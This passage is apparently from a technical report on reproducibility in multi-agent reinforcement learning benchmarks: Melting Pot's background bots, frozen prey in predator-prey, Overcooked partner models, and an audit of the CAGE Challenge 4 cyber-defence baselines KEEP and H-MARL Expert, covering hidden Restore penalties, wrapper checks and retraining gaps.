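Here π_z(a | x) is the probability that component policy z assigns to action a after observations x. The weights α_z(e) add up to 1 and depend on the goal, so changing the goal changes the mixture. During training, the goal switches at random intervals and the network earns reward for following the current goal. In a scenario, the puppeteer sets the goal with if-then rules, such as "if at least two other players are cleaning, clean; otherwise, eat".

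Puppets are easier to adapt than pure saved models, because a newcomer can read their rules and change a number from two to three without training anything. A pure saved model can't be edited this way because all of its behaviour is in the weights. A puppet still depends on its network to carry out the goals its puppeteer sets. If the goal is to clean the river, for example, the network must already be able to reach it.

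Rules that are easy to change can also differ between versions of a scenario with the same name. Both papers describe a Clean Up scenario called "Focals are visited by one reciprocator", with six focal agents and one puppet. In the 2021 paper, the puppet cleans if at least one other player is cleaning, but in *Melting Pot 2.0* at least two others must be cleaning. If the focal team has a single dedicated cleaner, only the 2021 puppet helps. *Melting Pot 2.0* also shortens the cycle of the bots that alternate between cleaning and eating from 250 steps to 200. A score for "Clean Up, scenario 4" is therefore hard to interpret without the version number.

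The ranking of algorithms also changed between the two papers. In 2021, V-MPO came first, followed by OPRE (an algorithm designed for multi-agent games) and A3C. In *Melting Pot 2.0*, A3C came first under its new name, ahead of V-MPO and OPRE. The main hypothesis in *Melting Pot 2.0* is that A3C benefited from PopArt, a component that keeps rewards of very different sizes on one scale. Only V-MPO had used it in 2021. That seems plausible, but the scenarios, bots and computing setup had also changed, so the published scores aren't enough to identify the cause.

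### Adding a scenario by the official guide

Google DeepMind's guide to extending Melting Pot covers the process in under a page:

1. Train the bots. The whole instruction is "Pretrain bots however you like."
2. Export each bot as a SavedModel, a TensorFlow format that stores a network's weights together with the computation needed to run it.
3. Put the files in a folder named after the substrate.
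4. Register each bot with its name, its substrate and its model. For a puppet, the entry also specifies the puppeteer and its settings.
5. Write the scenario entry, with a plain-language description, optional tags, the substrate, the number of focal agents, the number of background bots and the set of bots to draw from.

The guide's example scenario has four focal agents and three background bots, drawn from a set of three. No field records a bot's reward, algorithm, training companions or seed. A contributor could follow every instruction and still leave the next user with only a working network and a sentence or two about what it does.

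This freedom makes sense for whoever builds the test. A bot only has to behave as intended, and Leibo and colleagues say the suite will improve over time partly because better algorithms should produce better bots. But it creates difficulties for anyone who later wants to alter the scenario. Asking contributors to include their training configuration would not have restricted how they train.

The template for the scenario entry is probably out of date, because it has no field for players' roles. According to Google DeepMind's *Releases*, scenarios have had to specify roles since version 2.0.0 (November 2022). A role determines what a player can observe and do, so predators and prey, for example, can have different abilities. A newcomer would do better to copy a recent entry from the code.

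### Clean Up with ten players on a larger map

The reciprocator scenario in *Melting Pot 2.0* has six focal agents and one puppet. To change the mix to five focal agents and two reciprocators on the original map, a researcher only has to edit two numbers in the scenario entry. The existing puppet should work because the game still has seven players. Adapting the scenario to ten players on a larger map is harder.

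Adapting a scenario begins with the substrate. Since version 2, the code has built each substrate from a list of roles, one per player, and the list can be any length between a minimum and a maximum. If Clean Up's range includes ten players, the researcher only needs to supply a longer list. Otherwise they have to edit the substrate itself, which they also have to do to enlarge the map. Google DeepMind provides a tutorial and reusable components for editing substrates.

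The old checkpoint will probably still load, because a Melting Pot player's observation stays the same size however many players there are and however large the map is, unlike a predator's observation in predator-prey, which grows with each obstacle. The player normally sees 11 by 11 squares around itself, as a colour image of 88 by 88 pixels. Reuse can still fail silently, though, because of unfamiliar inputs or outdated incentives. A puppet normally sees nine squares ahead. If it learned to navigate a map where the river was just out of view, it might wander or give up on a map where the river is 30 squares away.

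After registering the old bot, the researcher therefore has to decide whether to retrain it before using its scores. A reasonable test is to repeat the makers' own quality control by running the puppet on the new map for 10 to 30 episodes, varying how many other players clean, and checking that the puppet cleans when it should. If it does, retraining isn't necessary, though a paper should still report that the bot came from a smaller map.

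If the puppet fails, the researcher has to retrain its network. To make a comparable one, they need to know which events earned reward under each goal and how much, how often the goals switched, who else was in the game, the algorithm settings, how long training lasted and how the final network was chosen. The papers describe the architecture and the random switching of goals but leave out most of the rest. For the Clean Up bots that nearly always clean, the papers describe the behaviour but not the reward that produced it. The researcher can invent a reward and adjust it until the bot matches the description, but the result will be a new co-player, and the researcher will have only a few sentences to judge how closely it resembles the old one.

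A puppet that works perfectly may still pose a different problem in the larger game. Its rule requires two cleaners among six other players, but the larger game has nine other players. The researcher could defensibly keep the threshold at two, which makes the condition easier to meet, or raise it to three to keep the proportion at a third.

The new scenario also needs its own scoring scale. Melting Pot rescales returns so that the worst agent gets 0 and the best gets 1. The worst is often an agent that acts at random, and the best an "exploiter", which is trained directly on the test scenario for up to a billion steps. But *Melting Pot 2.0* lists scenarios in which the exploiter did no better than random play, including the one where three free riders visit Clean Up, and warns that other agents' scores then look artificially high. On some of the cooking scenarios, the random agent beat every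 trained agent because it stayed out of the bots' way, much like the untrained cooks in Luo and Li's experiment. Publishing only rescaled scores for a new scenario would hide problems like these.

### What users reported

In October 2021, a GitHub user who is apparently Lukas Schäfer, later a co-author of the standard MARL textbook, asked whether the developers planned to release scripts for their evaluation protocol (LukasSchaefer, 2021, *Melting Pot Testing*). He had found the saved models and the code that loads scenarios, but he could not readily tell how to evaluate a trained population as the paper describes. The closest he had found was a file for testing the software.

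Joel Leibo replied six days later that the scenarios already contain their background populations. A scenario with three focal agents and five bots has eight players in each episode, but its player count is listed as 3 because it covers only the focal agents. By the next day Schäfer had mostly worked out the procedure, but he was now getting warnings, apparently at every step, that the software had received unexpected values and replaced them with nothing. These values included a player's position, orientation and slot number. He asked whether he should worry. Edgar Duéñez-Guzmán, another of Melting Pot's makers, answered that the observation format differs between training and play and that the warnings were safe to ignore. Nobody objected, and he closed the thread in December.

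The thread shows a gap in the documentation, which the maintainers closed in ten days, but no evidence of wrong results. Similar warnings could also have come from a harmful mismatch, in which a checkpoint loads but receives the wrong inputs. Schäfer could not rule this out without knowing the training format, so he had to ask the people who had trained the bots. His concern was also reasonable because version 1.0.1, released eight days before he opened the thread, had fixed a bug that, according to Google DeepMind, gave bots incorrect timesteps (the information they receive at each step).

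Lightrun's *Cannot load bots trained with self_play_train.py* records a 2022 issue in which a user had more trouble with the guide's export step. The user trained an agent with the project's own example script, saved it and tried to load it as a bot, but the loader stopped with an error because the saved file lacked functions the loader needed. The maintainers reported a fix in May 2022, and a release that August added a loader compatible with TensorFlow 1. Even a working script would not have shown how the suite's bots were made, because the suite's authors "never used this example training script in their own work", according to a copy of the project's front page in Ecosyste.ms' *dm-meltingpot*.

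Later Google DeepMind release notes record several changes to what the focal agents face:

| Release | Change |
|---|---|
| 1.0.3 (March 2022) | Corrected which players count as focal in games between teams |
| 1.0.4 (August 2022) | Stopped puppets in the same scenario from sharing their internal state |
| 2.0.0 (November 2022) | Replaced every scenario, bot and substrate from version 1 |
| 2.1.0 (December 2022) | Began drawing a new set of bots at the start of each episode |
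| 2.4.0 (December 2024) | Corrected a Clean Up scenario that had loaded the wrong puppet, and deleted a duplicate scenario |

The last of these errors came from scenarios written for a 2023 contest. The wrong puppet was a "nice" variant of the intended one, with an almost identical name. The software ran normally, so a user relying on the scenario's name and description would have had no reason to suspect that it contained a different bot. The maintainers flagged both errors in the release that introduced them but took six months to publish the correction. A team that wants to reproduce a score therefore needs the exact release as well as the scenario's name. For a score from 2021, that means installing version 1, because the current package no longer contains those bots.

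Melting Pot now installs with a single command on common systems. It depends on the game engine DeepMind Lab2D, which comes prebuilt only for some systems and has to be compiled on others. The project's development container doesn't work on newer Macs, but Farama Foundation's *Melting Pot* page offers a separate container recipe to make the suite reproducible across platforms. The dependency list in Ecosyste.ms doesn't fix a TensorFlow version, so a fresh installation may combine old bots with a newer TensorFlow than their makers tried. The container recipe could help with this too. No user report here describes a bot that broke for this reason, but recording the version in a paper would still be a sensible precaution.

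The project is still active but no longer changes much. The newest version listed in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of dm-meltingpot* is 2.4.0, from December 2024, and MeshKore's *meltingpot* (2026), an entry in a software directory, dates the repository's latest activity to April 2026. In the year to about August 2025, automated accounts opened 46 of the 48 proposed code changes. Users opened five issues that year, and issues took six months to close on average, compared with about one month over the project's lifetime. A question like Schäfer's would probably take longer to get an answer today.

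By then users had opened 61 issues, which is too few to estimate how often people struggle with the bots, and the count misses people who gave up quietly or never needed help. None of the reports described here comes from someone who tried to retrain a bot from its published description. The papers clearly omit rewards and training lengths, but how far a retrained bot would differ from the original is untested. Melting Pot alone can't show how common such gaps are in MARL, but it does show that a project can release every checkpoint, and so give everyone the same test, without providing enough information to rebuild the bots for a different test.

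## One task name, different co-players: predator-prey and Overcooked across papers

Predator-prey doesn't come with standard bots, whereas everyone who installs the same release of Melting Pot gets the same ones. Papers that use MPE's "simple tag" have trained their own prey, written its policy by hand or let it learn alongside the predators, and some have also changed the number of predators.

The game's code calls the predators "adversaries" and the prey the "good agent", which is confusing because the adversaries are usually the agents under evaluation. The default game, described at the start, has three predators, one prey, 10 points per hit and 25 steps. According to Farama Foundation, the prey's penalty for running away is zero within 0.9 units of the centre, rises to 1 at a distance of 1, and then grows exponentially up to 10. The penalty doesn't directly enter the predators' score,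 but it affects the prey they face, because a prey that trains with it has a reason to stay within reach.

### Why researchers freeze the prey

If the prey learns too, the predators' score depends on how well both sides have learned. *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments* (2021) trained predators and prey together and describes a "constant tug-of-war" in which the predators' score rises as they learn to cooperate, then falls as the prey learns to dodge. MAPPO's predators scored much higher than those of most other algorithms. The paper takes this as a sign that they had learned to trap the prey. That is plausible, but their score would also have been higher if the prey had learned badly.

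Swapping opponents can separate the two explanations. *Learning Attentional Communication for Multi-Agent Cooperation* (2018) did this in a game with 60 predators and 20 prey. After each method had trained its own predators and prey together, predators from the paper's new method, ATOC, played against the competing methods' prey, and the competing methods' predators played against ATOC's prey. ATOC's predators performed best. This is better evidence of their strength than a score against their own prey, but a later paper can extend the comparison only if it has the original trained prey.

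*Multi-agent Policy Optimization with Approximatively Synchronous Advantage Estimation* (2020) instead always trained the opposing side with COMA, an older MARL method. The opponents still differed because each group learned against different rivals, so a good predator team may well have trained its prey to be better too.

Having all researchers use the same frozen prey policy avoids this. It also makes the task cooperative, because the prey becomes part of the environment (the averaging formula given earlier makes this exact) and the remaining agents have the same goal. The task therefore suits methods such as QMIX, which need a shared team reward.

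### Where the prey came from

The easiest prey to reuse comes with EPyMARL, a library of MARL algorithms. Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues released it with *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2021), which compares nine algorithms on 25 tasks. A footnote and an appendix both explain that the team trained all four agents together for 25,000 episodes, then kept the prey and froze its policy. They used MADDPG, a method in which each agent has its own policy, but its critic uses all agents' observations and actions during training. The older EPyMARL instructions point to the trained agents in the repository, and users can load the prey with the option "PretrainedTag".

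The current instructions in uoe-agents' *Extended Python MARL framework* explain how to load the prey but not how the team trained it. The paper briefly describes the training, though someone who read only the repository's front page might think it was undocumented. The paper gives no seed for the prey and doesn't mention whether the team chose it from several runs. These omissions don't matter to someone who loads the released weights, but they would matter to someone who needed a comparable prey for a game with four predators.

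In February 2026, Zhang and Mazumdar trained their own prey for *Provably Convergent Actor-Critic for MARL through Risk-aversion*. Their algorithm makes agents cautious about what the others might do, but they trained the prey alongside two predators using a version without this caution, for 20,000 episodes of 50 steps. They then froze the prey and trained new pairs of predators against it for 50,000 episodes. An appendix lists the learning rates, network sizes, batch size and other settings for both stages. Neither the main text nor that appendix links to the code or the weights, so a reader could use the paper to train a similar prey but not to run the same one.

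With one fewer predator, a prey observes 12 numbers, but EPyMARL's released prey network takes 14, so they could not have reused it as it was. Training a new prey was therefore reasonable.

*FACMAC* (2020), named after the algorithm it introduces, uses a hand-written rule instead of a trained policy to make the prey flee from the closest predator. It also changes the playing field so that an agent that leaves at one edge comes back at the opposite one, which stops predators from pinning the prey in a corner. The paper uses teams of three, six and nine predators, and the same rule works for all of them, whereas a trained prey would probably need a new network for each. But a prey that reacts only to the closest predator may be easy to herd, and a team that learns to do this could look better than it is.

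In offline work, a frozen prey could affect both the recorded data and the final test. *Plan Better Amid Conservatism* (2021) introduces an offline method called OMAR and tests it on several tasks, including predator-prey. Its data came from policies trained to several levels of skill with MATD3, a relative of MADDPG. This explains how the recorded behaviour arose, but not where the prey came from.

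| Paper | Origin of the prey | Prey weights | Predators | Steps per episode | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papoudakis and colleagues | MADDPG, all agents together, 25,000 episodes | Public | 3 | 25 | Their own copy of MPE; PettingZoo in the current code |
| Zhang and Mazumdar | Their own algorithm without risk aversion, 20,000 episodes | No link in the main text or experiment appendix | 2 | 50 | MPE2 |
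| *FACMAC* | Hand-written rule | None needed | 3, 6 or 9 | – | Continuous version with wrap-around edges |
| *Plan Better Amid Conservatism* | – | – | – | – | MPE, version open |

A dash marks an open entry and is no evidence that the paper leaves the detail out.

### Which scores can be compared

The nine algorithms in the EPyMARL benchmark all faced the same prey, so their scores can be compared with each other. QMIX came first with a return of 31.18, followed by VDN (a simpler relative of QMIX) with 24.50. MAPPO reached 18.52, and MADDPG came eighth with 12.50.

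MADDPG also did worse than every algorithm except COMA on most of the other tasks, which Papoudakis and colleagues attribute to the way it handles discrete actions. Their explanation is enough to account for its predator-prey score, but the prey may also have had an effect. The prey had learned to evade only MADDPG predators, which could have made the task harder for MADDPG than for the other algorithms. Repeating the test with a second prey, trained with a different algorithm, would help show whether it did.

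Comparing across papers is much harder. Zhang and Mazumdar report 35.50 for MAPPO and 30.20 for MADDPG, both far above the EPyMARL figures. But their setup has a different prey, one fewer predator, and episodes twice as long, so the higher scores are not evidence that either algorithm improved.

The two papers probably score hits differently too. In simple tag, every predator normally gets 10 points when any of them hits the prey. *The Extended PyMARL Codebase for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a blog post by the library's makers, explains that EPyMARL adds the agents' rewards together. With three predators, one hit would add 30 to the team's return, and MAPPO's 18.52 would mean about 0.6 hits per episode. Zhang and Mazumdar label their detailed training curves as the reward of a single predator. If their final scores also give one predator's reward, 35.50 means about 3.6 hits per episode,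 or 1.8 per 25 steps. The smaller team would then have hit its prey about three times as often, but the scores can't show how much of this difference is due to the prey, the training or the software.

The current version of EPyMARL still adds the rewards by default, but users can now choose to average them. With the same predators and prey, a hit would then add 10 points instead of 30. Readers of a paper that reports only "return on simple tag with the pre-trained prey" can't tell which setting it used.

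The papers also summarize their results differently. Papoudakis and colleagues report the best average return from 41 evaluations during training, while Zhang and Mazumdar report the reward at the end. The "±" values are 95% confidence intervals in the EPyMARL table and standard deviations in Zhang and Mazumdar's, so readers can't compare the error bars directly.

Comparisons within Zhang and Mazumdar's paper are more reliable, but they still need care. Their risk-averse method scored 36.74, ahead of MAPPO by 1.24 points. With five runs each and standard deviations of 2.65 and 4.91, the standard error of that gap is about 2.5, so the higher average could easily be chance. Their main claim is that risk-averse training gives more consistent results. The evidence, all from a single prey, is good in the comparison with MADDPG, whose standard deviation was 9.53, and weaker in the comparison with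 MAPPO.

Rankings may carry over between papers better than scores. MAPPO's predators beat MADDPG's in the EPyMARL benchmark, in Zhang and Mazumdar's experiment, and in the 2021 study where the prey also learned. None of these results is conclusive alone, and in the 2021 study the two teams of predators faced different prey, but the agreement is modest evidence that the ranking doesn't depend on one particular prey.

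*FACMAC* shows that rankings can change between two games that share the name Continuous Predator-Prey, even when the prey isn't a trained network. In the paper's usual three-predator game, the standard version of its algorithm and a more flexible version did about equally well. In a variant with different rewards, also with three predators and one prey, the standard version learned nothing useful, while the flexible one learned to catch the prey.

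*Plan Better Amid Conservatism* puts its results on a scale that may look easier to compare:

normalized score = 100 × (S − S_random) / (S_expert − S_random)

S is the score of the method under test, S_random that of a random policy, and S_expert that of a fully trained one. OMAR's score of 66.7 on the medium-quality predator-prey data means it got two-thirds of the way from random to expert. How many hits that represents depends on the prey. Suppose random predators score 0. If the expert scores 30 against a difficult prey, 66.7 corresponds to about 20 points, but if the expert scores 90 against an easy one, it corresponds to about 60. Normalizing puts both papers' scores on the same scale, but it doesn't make their tasks the same. Some offline datasets also come from altered environments, a separate problem that the re-runs against strong baselines show.

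Even the environment's name and library aren't enough to identify the team size. *Learning from Multiple Independent Advisors in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes PettingZoo's simple tag as three predators chasing one prey, but its own experiments use eight predators, eight prey and five obstacles. Under the observation layout in the documentation, each predator would receive 60 numbers instead of 16. The paper states the change clearly, but someone who saw only "simple tag" in a results table would probably assume the wrong setup.

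Results from two papers are safest to compare when both load EPyMARL's released prey in the same version of the library, use the same episode length, number of predators and way of combining rewards, and report the same kind of score (best or final). If the papers meet only some of these conditions, their results may still support a rough comparison of rankings, but not a claim about how many points separate two methods.

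### Old prey in new versions of MPE

Simple tag now exists in both PettingZoo and the separate package MPE2 under the same name, simple_tag_v3, so a paper that gives only this name doesn't identify the package. Papers use both packages because the change is recent. Zhang and Mazumdar used MPE2 in February 2026, while *Enhancing the MADDPG Algorithm for Multi-Agent Learning* still named PettingZoo in June.

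Moving an old checkpoint from PettingZoo to MPE2 looks fairly safe with the default settings. The Farama Foundation documents the same number of agents and obstacles, the same rewards, and observations of the same length in both packages, so a prey policy that ran in PettingZoo should load in MPE2. The two simulators may still behave differently, so a short test run is worthwhile.

MPE2 also has new options, and some would change the task without stopping an old prey from loading:

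- A curriculum starts the prey at half speed, then raises it to 75% and finally to full speed. A frozen prey that had trained at full speed would be easier to catch in the early stages.
- Another option ends the episode as soon as the predators have caught every prey at the same moment. With a single prey, this means that the first hit ends the game, so a team that used to score several hits per episode would lose most of its points.
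- Agents can observe only their nearest neighbours. If a user limits the prey to its two nearest obstacles in the standard game, it still sees both, but the documentation suggests that the closer one now comes first. The old network would receive the right number of inputs in an unfamiliar order.

EPyMARL's original experiments used the team's own copy of MPE. According to *The Extended PyMARL Codebase for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, this copy fixed technical problems, such as the random seeding, without changing how the game plays. The current instructions have users run the pre-trained prey on PettingZoo's version instead, but don't mention whether the team retrained or adapted the prey.

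The order of the actions is worth checking because the published lists differ. Papoudakis and colleagues list the five actions as no movement, right, left, up and down, while the Farama Foundation lists them as no action, left, right, down and up. If both lists follow the numbering in the code, the current version would swap left with right and up with down for an unadapted prey, which is the kind of silent error described earlier.

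This may not happen in practice. The list in the paper could be an informal description, or the code that loads the prey could translate the actions. One way to check is to run the prey against predators that move at random, in both the old version and the current one, and count the hits. Random predators are suitable because swapping left with right makes no difference to them. A large rise in hits in the current version would suggest that the prey no longer flees properly. The old version is still available as release 1.0.0, which uoe-agents recommend to anyone who needs the software from before their July 2024 update. That release is also the better choice for reproducing the published scores.

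### Partners in Overcooked

The name Overcooked doesn't tell readers whether a benchmark uses a frozen partner. Papadopoulos and colleagues include it in PyMARLzoo+, their extension of EPyMARL, as one of several fully cooperative benchmarks, where an algorithm can train all the cooks together without a partner model. Luo and Li also tested their cooks with unfamiliar partners, and MAPPO's score dropped sharply, which shows that scores with familiar and unfamiliar partners aren't interchangeable.

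Other Overcooked studies use models of human players. Researchers usually build these models by behavioural cloning, which means recording people playing and training a network to predict what a person would do next in each situation. The frozen network then replaces the human partner, so researchers don't have to invite people to play thousands of games.

Two teams could train partner models on the same recorded games and still end up with different partners. They could select different players or kitchens, use different networks, or stop training at different points. One team might also add a rule for special cases, such as making a stuck cook move at random. Each of these choices could change how well a learning agent scores with the partner.

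Scores also depend on whether the agent trained with the same human model used to test it. If it did, it may simply have learned to fit that model's behavior. A fairer test uses a second model, made from recordings of different people. Two papers could therefore share every file and still report incomparable scores if one used a model for training and the other used it only for testing.

Comparing two such papers requires knowing whether they used the same partner weights, not just the same kitchen or the same human recordings. If one paper doesn't mention its weights, the partners may still have been the same, since the file may be in its code. But without that information, a difference of a few soups delivered could come from the partner as easily as from the algorithm.

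## Audits that re-run released policies and inspect the simulator

CAGE Challenge 4 avoids the biggest obstacle to comparing predator-prey scores across papers, because every defender can face the same scripted intruder, which comes with the simulator, and the two main baselines have public checkpoints. But in November 2026, Rice and colleagues published an audit that found other obstacles. They re-ran both baselines, read the simulator's code and recorded what the simulator did at every step. They reproduced both published scores, but a large part of each came from a penalty missing from the official reward tables, and both depended heavily on code outside the trained policy.

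### The benchmark and its two baselines

The Technical Cooperation Program (TTCP), a collaboration between the UK, the USA, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, runs CAGE Challenge 4. According to the official README, *CAGE Challenge 4*, five agents defend seven zones of a military network, each with a random number of machines between 4 and 16. The intruder starts in another, undefended zone. Simulated employees use the machines, and the defenders lose points when an employee can't work or reaches a compromised service, or when the intruder disrupts operations. They usually lose 1 point for a failed piece of work, but 10 in the zone that matters most to the current phase of the mission. An episode lasts 500 steps, and the leaderboard shows only the mean score over 100 episodes.

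The defenders can investigate a machine, set up a decoy service, remove malicious processes, block traffic between zones, or use Restore, which resets a machine to a known good state. Restore takes five steps, and the machine's users can't work in the meantime.

*Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (King, Bowman and Huang, 2025) describes the approach behind KEEP, which treats the computer network as a graph with machines as nodes and their connections as edges. The policy scores each possible action on each machine separately, so the same weights can handle a network that gains a machine.

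*Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Network Defense* (Singh, Rathbun and colleagues, 2024) divides network defense into levels. In its H-MARL Expert method, hand-written rules determine the next type of task, such as investigating or recovering a machine. A policy trained for that task then selects the action and the machine.

Other researchers adopted the defenders KEEP and H-MARL Expert largely because they could run them. KEEP came fifth of 14 entries in the challenge, and none of the four teams above it released code or a checkpoint. *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (Castro, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes KEEP as the only open-source entry on the leaderboard. H-MARL Expert appeared after the challenge, and its published score would have put it third.

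### Two successful reproductions

Rice and colleagues first had to resolve the software conflicts described earlier, which included a second undeclared setting for the machine-learning library PyTorch. They then made the random choices in KEEP's evaluation script repeatable, and a short test gave identical scores on two machines. They used the same 100 environment seeds for most comparisons so that they could compare two versions of a defender episode by episode. They also repeated each defender's evaluation with four different seeds.

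| Defender | Published score | Mean of four re-runs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| KEEP | −193.68 | −191.34 | −202.61 to −180.07 |
| H-MARL Expert | −129.53 | −131.34 | −140.61 to −122.08 |

As reproductions of finished policies, these are about as good as anyone could expect. But the intervals are each about 20 points wide, and the top two leaderboard entries, at −113.81 and −118.46, are only 4.65 points apart.

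Most of this uncertainty comes from the policy. KEEP gives each action a probability and picks one at random according to those probabilities, and a different pick early in an episode can change the rest of it. The official evaluation script sets a seed for the environment but not for these picks, so the same command gives a different score each time. In one two-episode test, it gave −196.5 and then −181.

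To measure the effect, Rice and colleagues replayed the same 100 episodes with different policy seeds. Scores for the same episode varied with a standard deviation of 59.39 points. The differences between episodes, such as an easier or harder network layout, had a standard deviation of only 21.03. The policy's own draws therefore account for this share of the variance:

59.39² / (59.39² + 21.03²) = 88.9%

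A few extreme episodes inflate the figure, which falls to 72.0% without the five most variable episodes. Its 95% interval runs from 71.6% to 99.8%. Even at the low end, the policy's draws matter much more than the choice of episodes.

A mean over 100 episodes has a standard error of about 6.3 points. The earlier variance formula left out noise from individual episodes, but a comparison of leaderboard scores has to include it. Four re-runs of the same KEEP policy produced means up to 14.9 points apart. The gap of about 50 points between KEEP and H-MARL Expert is far too large to be this kind of noise. The gap between the top two entries could easily be noise if their scores vary as much as KEEP's, and it would then take roughly 1,500 episodes per entry to make the gap twice its standard error. The organisers had been more careful in CAGE Challenge 2, where they ran 1,000 episodes per condition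 and published the seed and a confidence interval.

How the policy picks its actions matters even more than the seed. When Rice and colleagues made KEEP always take its most probable action, its mean score fell from −187.32 to −552.22. A KEEP score is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper reports whether the policy sampled its actions.

### Actions that disappear and still cost a point

According to TTCP's README, agents must wait for one action to finish before they "are prompted to launch another action". The simulator instead takes an action for every agent at every step and, if an agent is still busy, discards its new action without an error message. The evaluation record then shows "Sleep" for that step, as if the agent had chosen to do nothing.

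The simulator also deducts 1 point for every Restore it receives, including those it discards. If an agent starts to restore a machine and sends Restore again on each of the next four steps because the machine still looks infected, the simulator restores the machine once and deducts 5 points. A comment in the code describes the deduction as a penalty for the machine's downtime, but a discarded Restore causes no downtime.

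Developers could easily miss both rules. The README's reward tables don't list the penalty, although Singh and colleagues mention in their paper that defenders receive one for some actions, such as Restore. The standard observation includes the mission phase, blocked connections, alerts and messages, but not whether the agent is busy. An agent that relies on this observation has to keep count of its own actions.

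KEEP and H-MARL Expert avoid the problem through their wrappers, the layer of code between the simulator and the policy. Both wrappers check whether an agent is busy and, if so, stop the policy from sending a new order. Rice and colleagues switched these checks off and re-ran the same 100 episodes:

| | KEEP | H-MARL Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Score with the check | −187.32 | −136.43 |
| Score without the check | −286.90 | −282.41 |
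| Points lost | 99.58 | 145.98 |
| Restores sent to busy agents, per episode | 102.58 | 145.98 |

For H-MARL, the simulator carried out exactly the same actions with and without the check at every step of all 100 episodes. The network was equally well defended, yet the loss more than doubled. For KEEP, too, the extra charges account for the whole difference, within the margin of error. Against nine other intruders, KEEP's check made a difference of 82 to 155 points.

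A baseline on this benchmark therefore includes both its wrapper and its weights. A newcomer who loaded KEEP's checkpoint into a new wrapper without the check could lose about 100 points and blame the policy. Without their checks, the two defenders would be 4.49 points apart instead of 50.89.

The charge also affects the published comparison, in which both checks are on. KEEP sends 77.46 Restores per episode, and the charges for them make up 41.4% of its loss. H-MARL Expert sends 37.20, and the charges make up 27.3% of its loss. The difference in charges accounts for about 40 of the 51 points between the defenders. This is only an accounting of the losses, as Rice and colleagues point out, and doesn't explain why KEEP restores more machines or how it would score if it restored fewer. Still, H-MARL's lead is mostly in Restore charges, and much less in the damage and disruption that the reward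 tables list.

### How dropped actions can change a conclusion

Rice and colleagues originally wanted to study what a human supervisor could add to a learned defender. They used a simple script in place of the human. The script had information on which machines the intruder had compromised, and it ordered the agents responsible for those machines to restore them. For the first month, it sent these orders without checking whether the agents were busy.

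Rice and colleagues tested the supervisor script against Wrecker, a harsher intruder they had designed, which takes over machines faster and disrupts more services. Only 60.5% of the script's orders to KEEP's agents ran, and only 35.8% of its orders to H-MARL's agents. The supervisor recovered 48.7% of the extra loss that Wrecker caused KEEP, but only 14.0% of the extra loss it caused H-MARL. At first, they concluded that H-MARL's architecture was harder to direct.

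They then changed the script to wait until an agent was free. The shares rose to 67.3% for KEEP and 58.7% for H-MARL, so most of the apparent difference between the architectures had come from the timing of the orders. The change also weakened the conclusion that using decoys made one hand-written defender do 243.6 points worse than another, as the gap shrank to 40.7 points.

Nobody had published these conclusions, but similar errors could affect published work. Castro and colleagues tested a defender that chooses its actions with a large language model, and sorted 499 of its choices from one episode into groups by the reasons it gave. In a group of 101 choices, the common theme was that the agent was still setting up a decoy but ordered an investigation anyway. The simulator would have discarded any such order that arrived while the agent was busy.

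The maintainers regard the dropped actions as intended behaviour. In April 2024 they closed a question about these actions on the issue tracker, and the challenge lead explained that the simulator ignores additional actions while a defending agent is executing one. In a separate discussion about Restore charges, the maintainers wrote that they would probably leave the code alone, because changing it would make agents impossible to compare after the challenge. They planned to update the documentation instead.

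This is a reasonable position for a competition, since a new charging rule would make every old score obsolete. Rice and colleagues accept that the design is sound. They ask for an error message when an agent breaks the rule, a busy signal in the standard observation, and charges only for actions that the simulator accepts. Only the change to the charges would alter an existing agent's score if its behavior stayed the same. Listing the Restore charge in the README would not affect any scores, but the reward tables still omit it.

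TTCP (2024) lets each team submit its own wrapper along with its agents. According to an open report on the issue tracker, the evaluation script adds up the rewards this wrapper returns, even if they differ from the simulator's. A team could therefore change its own score, by accident or on purpose. Rice and colleagues give no example of a team that did.

### Retraining KEEP from its released code

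The released KEEP checkpoint reproduces its score, but its training is harder to reconstruct. King and colleagues' paper describes a million training episodes of 100 steps each. The released training code uses 500-step episodes and runs for 500,000 episodes by default, with a comment that the policy stops improving after about 50,000. By default, the code also builds a slightly smaller neural network than the one in the checkpoint. Nothing in the repository shows which settings produced the checkpoint.

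Rice and colleagues also found faults in the training code. It never sets a seed for the processes that play the episodes, so nobody can repeat a run exactly. Every training episode starts from the same network layout. The code generates 25 episodes for each policy update but trains on only five of them. Rice and colleagues fixed the seeding, supplied fresh layouts, kept the five episodes per update, and trained KEEP three times for 2,000 updates, the point at which, according to the comment, improvement should stop.

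The three policies scored −316.72, −218.71 and −189.97. Only the best reached the interval for the released checkpoint. The best and worst were both still improving when training stopped, so longer training might narrow the spread. The discarded episodes explain at most part of the shortfall. When Rice and colleagues let the policy learn from all 25 episodes, one seed closed about half the gap to the released score, while another showed no clear change.

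A paper that used the worst of these runs as its baseline could report beating KEEP by more than 100 points even if its defender were no better than the released one. The retraining can't show how King and colleagues produced their checkpoint, because the repairs changed the training procedure.

The busy check affects training as well as evaluation. Rice and colleagues trained KEEP with and without it on four seeds. After 100 updates, the policies trained without the check were ahead on every seed, by 454 to 1,654 points. From 200 updates on, they were behind on every seed, even when evaluated with the check on, so anyone relying on a short pilot run would have chosen the wrong method. The choice of whether to use the check is built into the released code without explanation, and a developer who reuses the wrapper adopts it, perhaps without noticing.

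### Five published comparisons

Rice and colleagues looked for four details in published comparisons: the exact checkpoint and code, the seeds and spread of scores, the scoring rule and scenario, and the intruder. They examined the official leaderboard and the 2026 results of four papers. Two of the papers present new defenders: ACDZero, which plans ahead by searching through possible actions, and HC-MARL, which arranges its agents in a hierarchy. The other two, Trident and an evaluation by Shaikh and colleagues, test attackers against existing defenders. None of the five comparisons provides all four details.

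| Comparison | Example of a missing or inconsistent detail |
|---|---|
| Leaderboard | One mean per entry, with no seeds or spread |
| Trident | Retrained KEEP, but the settings in its stored checkpoint differ from those in its text |
| ACDZero | Gives KEEP's standard deviation as 21.07, while re-runs gave 49.40 to 83.33 |
| HC-MARL | Uses seven defending agents, while the official scenario has five |
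| Shaikh and colleagues | Doesn't identify the H-MARL checkpoint or report seeds |

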